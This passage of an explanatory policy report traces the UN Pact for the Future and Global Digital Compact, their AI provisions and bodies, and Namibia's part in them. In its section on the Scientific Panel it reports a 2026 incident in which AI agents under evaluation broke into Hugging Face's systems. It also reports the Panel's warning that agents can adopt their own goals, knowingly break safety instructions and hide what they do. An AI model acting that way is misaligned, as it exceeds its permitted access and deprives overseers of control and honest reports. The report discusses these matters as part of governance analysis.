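Scholz told the Assembly that the Pact could serve as a compass towards cooperation instead of conflict, but warned that the road ahead was rocky, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. In his speech to the general debate, Mbumba gave a more specific reason for Namibia's involvement. He said that the Security Council and other international bodies fail to reflect Africa's needs and hopes, according to the United Nations summary.

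In Namibia, Henk Mudge, president of the Republican Party, accused Mbumba of signing away the country's sovereignty. He did so at a press conference that the Namibian newspaper New Era covered in a video of 2 October, *RP declines UN Pact* (Sipunga, 2024). National elections were due in November, and Mudge predicted that the truth about the Pact would "break the back" of Swapo, the governing party.

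Mudge said that the Pact would require everyone to have a biometric digital ID, Mukube reported in *RP rejects UN pact*. He saw it as a plan for one world government with a single religion and currency. He also claimed that artificial intelligence would enforce the rules and punish people who spread unapproved information, according to Shihapela of the Namibian broadcaster NBC. The Pact contains no such ID requirement, plan for world government or system of AI enforcement.

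Mudge's other objection, about procedure, deserved a more serious answer. He argued that neither the president nor the cabinet could commit the country to such an agreement without Parliament. Peter Katjavivi, the Speaker of the National Assembly, replied that Parliament's approval was unnecessary because the Pact continued development policies it was already dealing with. A stronger reply is that there was nothing to ratify. Namibian media reported that Mbumba had "signed" the Pact, but it was a resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly, and heads of state do not sign those. Parliament could still have debated the Pact, and the government had plenty of time to arrange this during the almost two years it spent leading the talks.

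*Spread of misinformation about Pact for the Future condemned*, by Terblanché, reports that the foreign ministry's executive director, Penda Naanda, called Mudge's allegations baseless and promised further national consultations on the development goals. On 17 October, at the briefing where he mentioned the critical letters, Mbumba said that neither the Pact nor its annexes "impose any legal obligations on the Namibian Government". He also assigned the prime minister, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, to work out how Namibia's policies could better respond to the Pact.

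### Carrying out the Pact

Other institutions would have to deliver much of what developing countries wanted from the Pact. In paragraph 78(b), for instance, states invite the IMF to review how the world handles sovereign debt. Japan said such actions should be taken jointly with the governing boards of the financial institutions, where rich countries hold most of the votes. Cuba wanted the Secretary-General to set a timetable for the development banks to offer poorer countries better terms. The UN could act faster when it did not need outside permission, as with the biennial summit that the Secretary-General hosted in September 2025.

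The UN has tied the Pact to its development work in Namibia. In a press release, it presents the Pact as a global framework for supporting national priorities, alongside its cooperation framework with Namibia for 2025–2029. Hopolang Phororo, the UN's resident coordinator in the country, wrote that the Pact "provides entry points" for the priorities in that cooperation framework (Phororo, in *Turning aspirations into action*). These connections are loose, and the priorities were already Namibia's own.

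Namibia also changed governments in 2025, leaving the task Mbumba had set to a new team. Before the Assembly's session that September, the political analyst Henning Melber said that Namibia had little to offer as a follow-up to the Pact after the transition, Shipena reports in *Namibia’s focus at UNGA80 may drift from Pact of the Future agenda*.

Naanda, who had defended the Pact against Mudge, has since become Namibia's ambassador to the UN. At an informal Assembly meeting to take stock of the Pact, he called for immediate, concrete steps to reform global governance, nbc Digital News reported. He wanted states to act on their commitments nationally, regionally and internationally before they review the Pact in 2028, at the start of the Assembly's 83rd session.

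## The provisions on AI and what became of them

World leaders adopted two sets of commitments on AI on 22 September 2024, each drafted by a different pair of ambassadors. Namibia and Germany's text is in Action 27 of the Pact, in the chapter on peace and security, and covers autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. Nearly everything else on AI is in the Global Digital Compact, which Sweden's Anna Karin Eneström and Zambia's Chola Milambo drafted. The UN has since set up both AI bodies that the Compact promised, but neither may deal with military AI.

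### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human control. In the pact's zero draft of January 2024, Gertze and Leendertse proposed that states commit to concluding a legally binding instrument on these weapons "without delay". The instrument would ban lethal systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in line with the laws of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

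Gertze and Leendertse went further in May with Rev.1, the next UN text, which set a deadline of 2026. Guterres wanted the same date, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. They also widened the ban to any weapon that selects targets and applies force without human control, even if someone could use it lawfully.

The co-facilitators gave up almost all of this in Rev.2, the July draft. Under this draft, states would "advance with urgency discussions" in the existing talks, with no deadline, no ban and no indication of whether the result would be binding. Those talks take place in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The group works by consensus, and its mandate is to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according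 to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A state that opposes a ban can therefore block it there as easily as it could in the Pact negotiations.

The adopted text kept the call for urgent discussions but dropped Rev.2's description of the danger. In *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, blames "a tiny minority of states" and names Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The campaign is a party to the dispute, and outsiders can hardly check its list because the co-facilitators stopped attributing proposals to delegations in May. If the list is right, the resistance crossed the usual divide between Russia and the West.

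The promise on other military AI weakened in the same way. In the zero draft, states would develop "norms, rules and principles" for its design, development and use. In Rev.1 they would "establish robust mechanisms", in Rev.2 "identify and address the risks", and in the adopted text only "continue to assess" them. The first two drafts also promised stronger oversight of AI used to maintain peace and security, which Rev.2 left out. A UN summary still lists the result among steps "to avoid the weaponization of emerging domains and technologies", which is a generous description of a promise of more talks and assessment.

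In the First Committee, where the General Assembly discusses disarmament, states sponsoring a draft resolution on military AI soon cited the Pact's decision to keep assessing the risks. In June 2026 states met in Geneva to discuss how to respond to AI in the military domain.

In early September 2026, 128 states in the expert group reached consensus on a text on autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Under Rev.1, they would have concluded a binding treaty by the end of that year, and the International Committee of the Red Cross still wants binding rules. Action 27 probably contributed little to the September text, since the group was already working on an instrument before the Summit.

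### How the Compact's two bodies took shape

In their zero draft of 1 April 2024, reproduced in Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact*, Eneström and Milambo wrote that states had "a unique opportunity" to lay the foundations for international governance of AI. They proposed a panel of scientists and an annual dialogue.

The panel would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months and give early warning where necessary. It would also help develop common definitions and assessment methods for AI. The dialogue would bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. These experts would try to make countries' safety frameworks compatible. Eneström and Milambo also proposed a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025.

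| Version | Scientific body | Regular meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Panel on AI | Annual global dialogue |
| Rev.1, 15 May | Panel on AI and emerging technologies | International Contact Group on AI Governance |
| Rev.2, 26 June | Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

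In Rev.1 the co-facilitators added emerging technologies to the panel's subject and turned the dialogue into a "contact group", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. The new name suggests a working body more than an open debate. Six weeks later they reversed both changes. They also removed the panel's role in developing definitions and methods, described the dialogue's tasks more loosely and deleted the fund's target, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*.

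Rev.2 changed the panel's purpose by replacing scientific "consensus" on AI with scientific "understanding". Governments know from climate negotiations that a scientific consensus is harder to ignore, whereas an understanding leaves more room to disagree. Rev.2 also added references to the "non-military domain", although the zero draft had already limited the dialogue's work on safety standards to non-military AI. Some of these changes weakened the text, but Rev.2 also added a goal of "robust human oversight of AI systems".

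After states objected to Rev.3 under the silence procedure in July, Eneström and Milambo produced Rev.4 in late August. In the adopted Compact, states commit to establish a multidisciplinary panel within the UN, with balanced geographical representation, to promote scientific understanding through assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also commit to start a dialogue among governments and all relevant stakeholders alongside existing UN meetings. They left membership, selection and reporting to further talks. The Compact replaced the proposed fund with a request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options.

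### "Truly universal agreement"

Guterres told the Summit that the Compact included the first "truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. The best support for this claim is the breadth of participation. The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had already produced AI principles, but most governments belong to neither. Every UN member could negotiate the Compact, and none asked for a vote on it.

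Even so, Argentina and Russia dissociated themselves from the Compact. It was not clearly the first of its kind either, since its zero draft referred to the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's members had adopted in 2021. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time, so Guterres could at least say that the Compact, unlike the recommendation, included the leading AI power.

"Agreement" is the less accurate part of his phrase, and the Compact is better described as a nearly universal agreement to start working on AI governance. States agreed to create one body to study AI and another to discuss it, but no government or company has to change how it builds or uses the technology.

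The two largest AI powers both sought a role for the UN in AI in 2024. The United States put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March, and China followed in July with one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. American support ended with the change of administration in January 2025.

### Setting up the Scientific Panel

In January 2025, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain began leading talks on how the two bodies would work. By June they had reached a third revision, which limited the whole resolution to non-military AI. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, that draft included rules to protect the Panel's independence that barred UN employees from serving, allowed no more than two members of any nationality, and required members to disclose conflicts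 of interest.

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025 and kept the limit to non-military AI. That limit makes agreement easier, because governments rarely let outsiders examine their armed forces. It also prevents the Panel from assessing some of the most dangerous uses of AI. In Action 27, states promise only in general terms to assess those uses themselves.

IT-Online reported that the Panel has 40 members, who come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. They first met on 3 March 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate.

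In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, described the Panel's difficulty. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argued that similar bodies on climate and biodiversity had helped bring about collective action when they kept this balance, and that institutions lose authority when they do not.

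### The Panel's findings and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that waiting for firm evidence could leave them no time to use it.

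Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) led with the finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, specify that this refers to software tasks done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They also pick out these findings:

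- Among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent.
- The gap between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as from unequal access to it.
- There are documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter or agree with their users too readily.

Bengio said in the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This protects the Panel from some governments' objections, but also lets every government draw the conclusion it prefers.

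Critics still thought the report was political. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to its definition of AI. He argued that the Panel had adapted definitions by the OECD and the European Union in a way that made the people who design and build AI less visible. Policies that borrow the definition could omit them too. Salvaggio conceded that the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", so the Panel did not ignore human responsibility. His worry about the definition is still reasonable, because other institutions copy definitions more readily than findings. It also suggests why states may have been wary of giving the Panel a formal role in definitions.

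Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues made a different objection in Tech Policy Press, arguing that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

The Panel's next publication was a brief on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came out on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, so it evidently changed its order of work.

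*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and it distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen later. The brief is close to the "early warning" that Eneström and Milambo had wanted from the panel in their zero draft.

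### The first Global Dialogue

The president of the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025. Consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments' top priority was capacity-building, while most other groups put safety first.

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most UN members attended, though counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states.

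Tammsaar had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September. They found "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, sets out:

1. AI could do much for development, but countries must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
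2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third point looks less settled in the speeches. Three international lawyers, writing for EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the G77 and China. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay, whose delegation also delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2026), raised human rights only when speaking for itself. The omission suggests that the G77 could not agree on a line about human rights or did not think one worth the effort, though leaving them out of a short speech is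 not the same as opposing them.

The lawyers thought access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development and nearly everyone supports it. They found little in the speeches about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

### The great powers keep their options open

The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Less than two weeks earlier, at a meeting in Washington on technology supply chains, the Trump administration had rejected efforts to create a global governance framework for AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said there that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Many other participants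 in the Dialogue hope it will lead to the kind of global framework the United States opposes.

The meeting was a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Germany, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined there. Ambassadors from all three had led UN negotiations or meetings described here, so supporting the UN process has not stopped these governments from working with Washington outside it.

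China supports the UN forum but has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to host in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The EU put more weight on the Panel. According to Tanner and colleagues, its representative asked in Geneva for scientific findings that all sides could trust as independent, and warned countries against undercutting each other's rules. Russia's clearest position on the Compact remains its dissociation in 2024.

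Defenders of the Dialogue mostly point to who takes part. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls it a "rare opportunity" while other channels for cooperation are shrinking, and welcomes the choice of two smaller countries as co-chairs. Several experts at a Brookings discussion in July saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, though others there found it abstract.

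The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. The Pact's negotiators faced the same problem. The Dialogue has so far avoided the hardest part, getting 193 governments to approve a text, because its co-chairs could summarise disagreements in their own words.

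### Namibia's part

Emma Theofelus, the minister of information and communication technology, represented Namibia at the Geneva session. In a session on bridging AI divides, she called for more investment in digital infrastructure and skills and for equitable access to AI (Simeon, 2026, *Namibia calls for greater investment and global cooperation to bridge AI divide*). Most governments had the same priorities in the consultations. At the close, she warned that biased AI could undo progress on gender equality, a less common subject (Simeon, 2026, *Theofelus warns that biased AI threatens gains in gender equality*).

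Namibia also belongs to the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and technology executives, and its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The Compact did not create this commission, and Namibia has no special role in the two bodies the Compact did create.

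### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs and the Panel's next annual report. The co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities for international AI governance.

States must also decide whether the Dialogue will hold a third session. The Panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, as participants in the Brookings discussion noted. The Compact schedules its high-level review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which does not open until September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that the review will coincide with the Dialogue's May session. In their June 2025 draft, the negotiators wanted another pair of co-facilitators to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance before the review.
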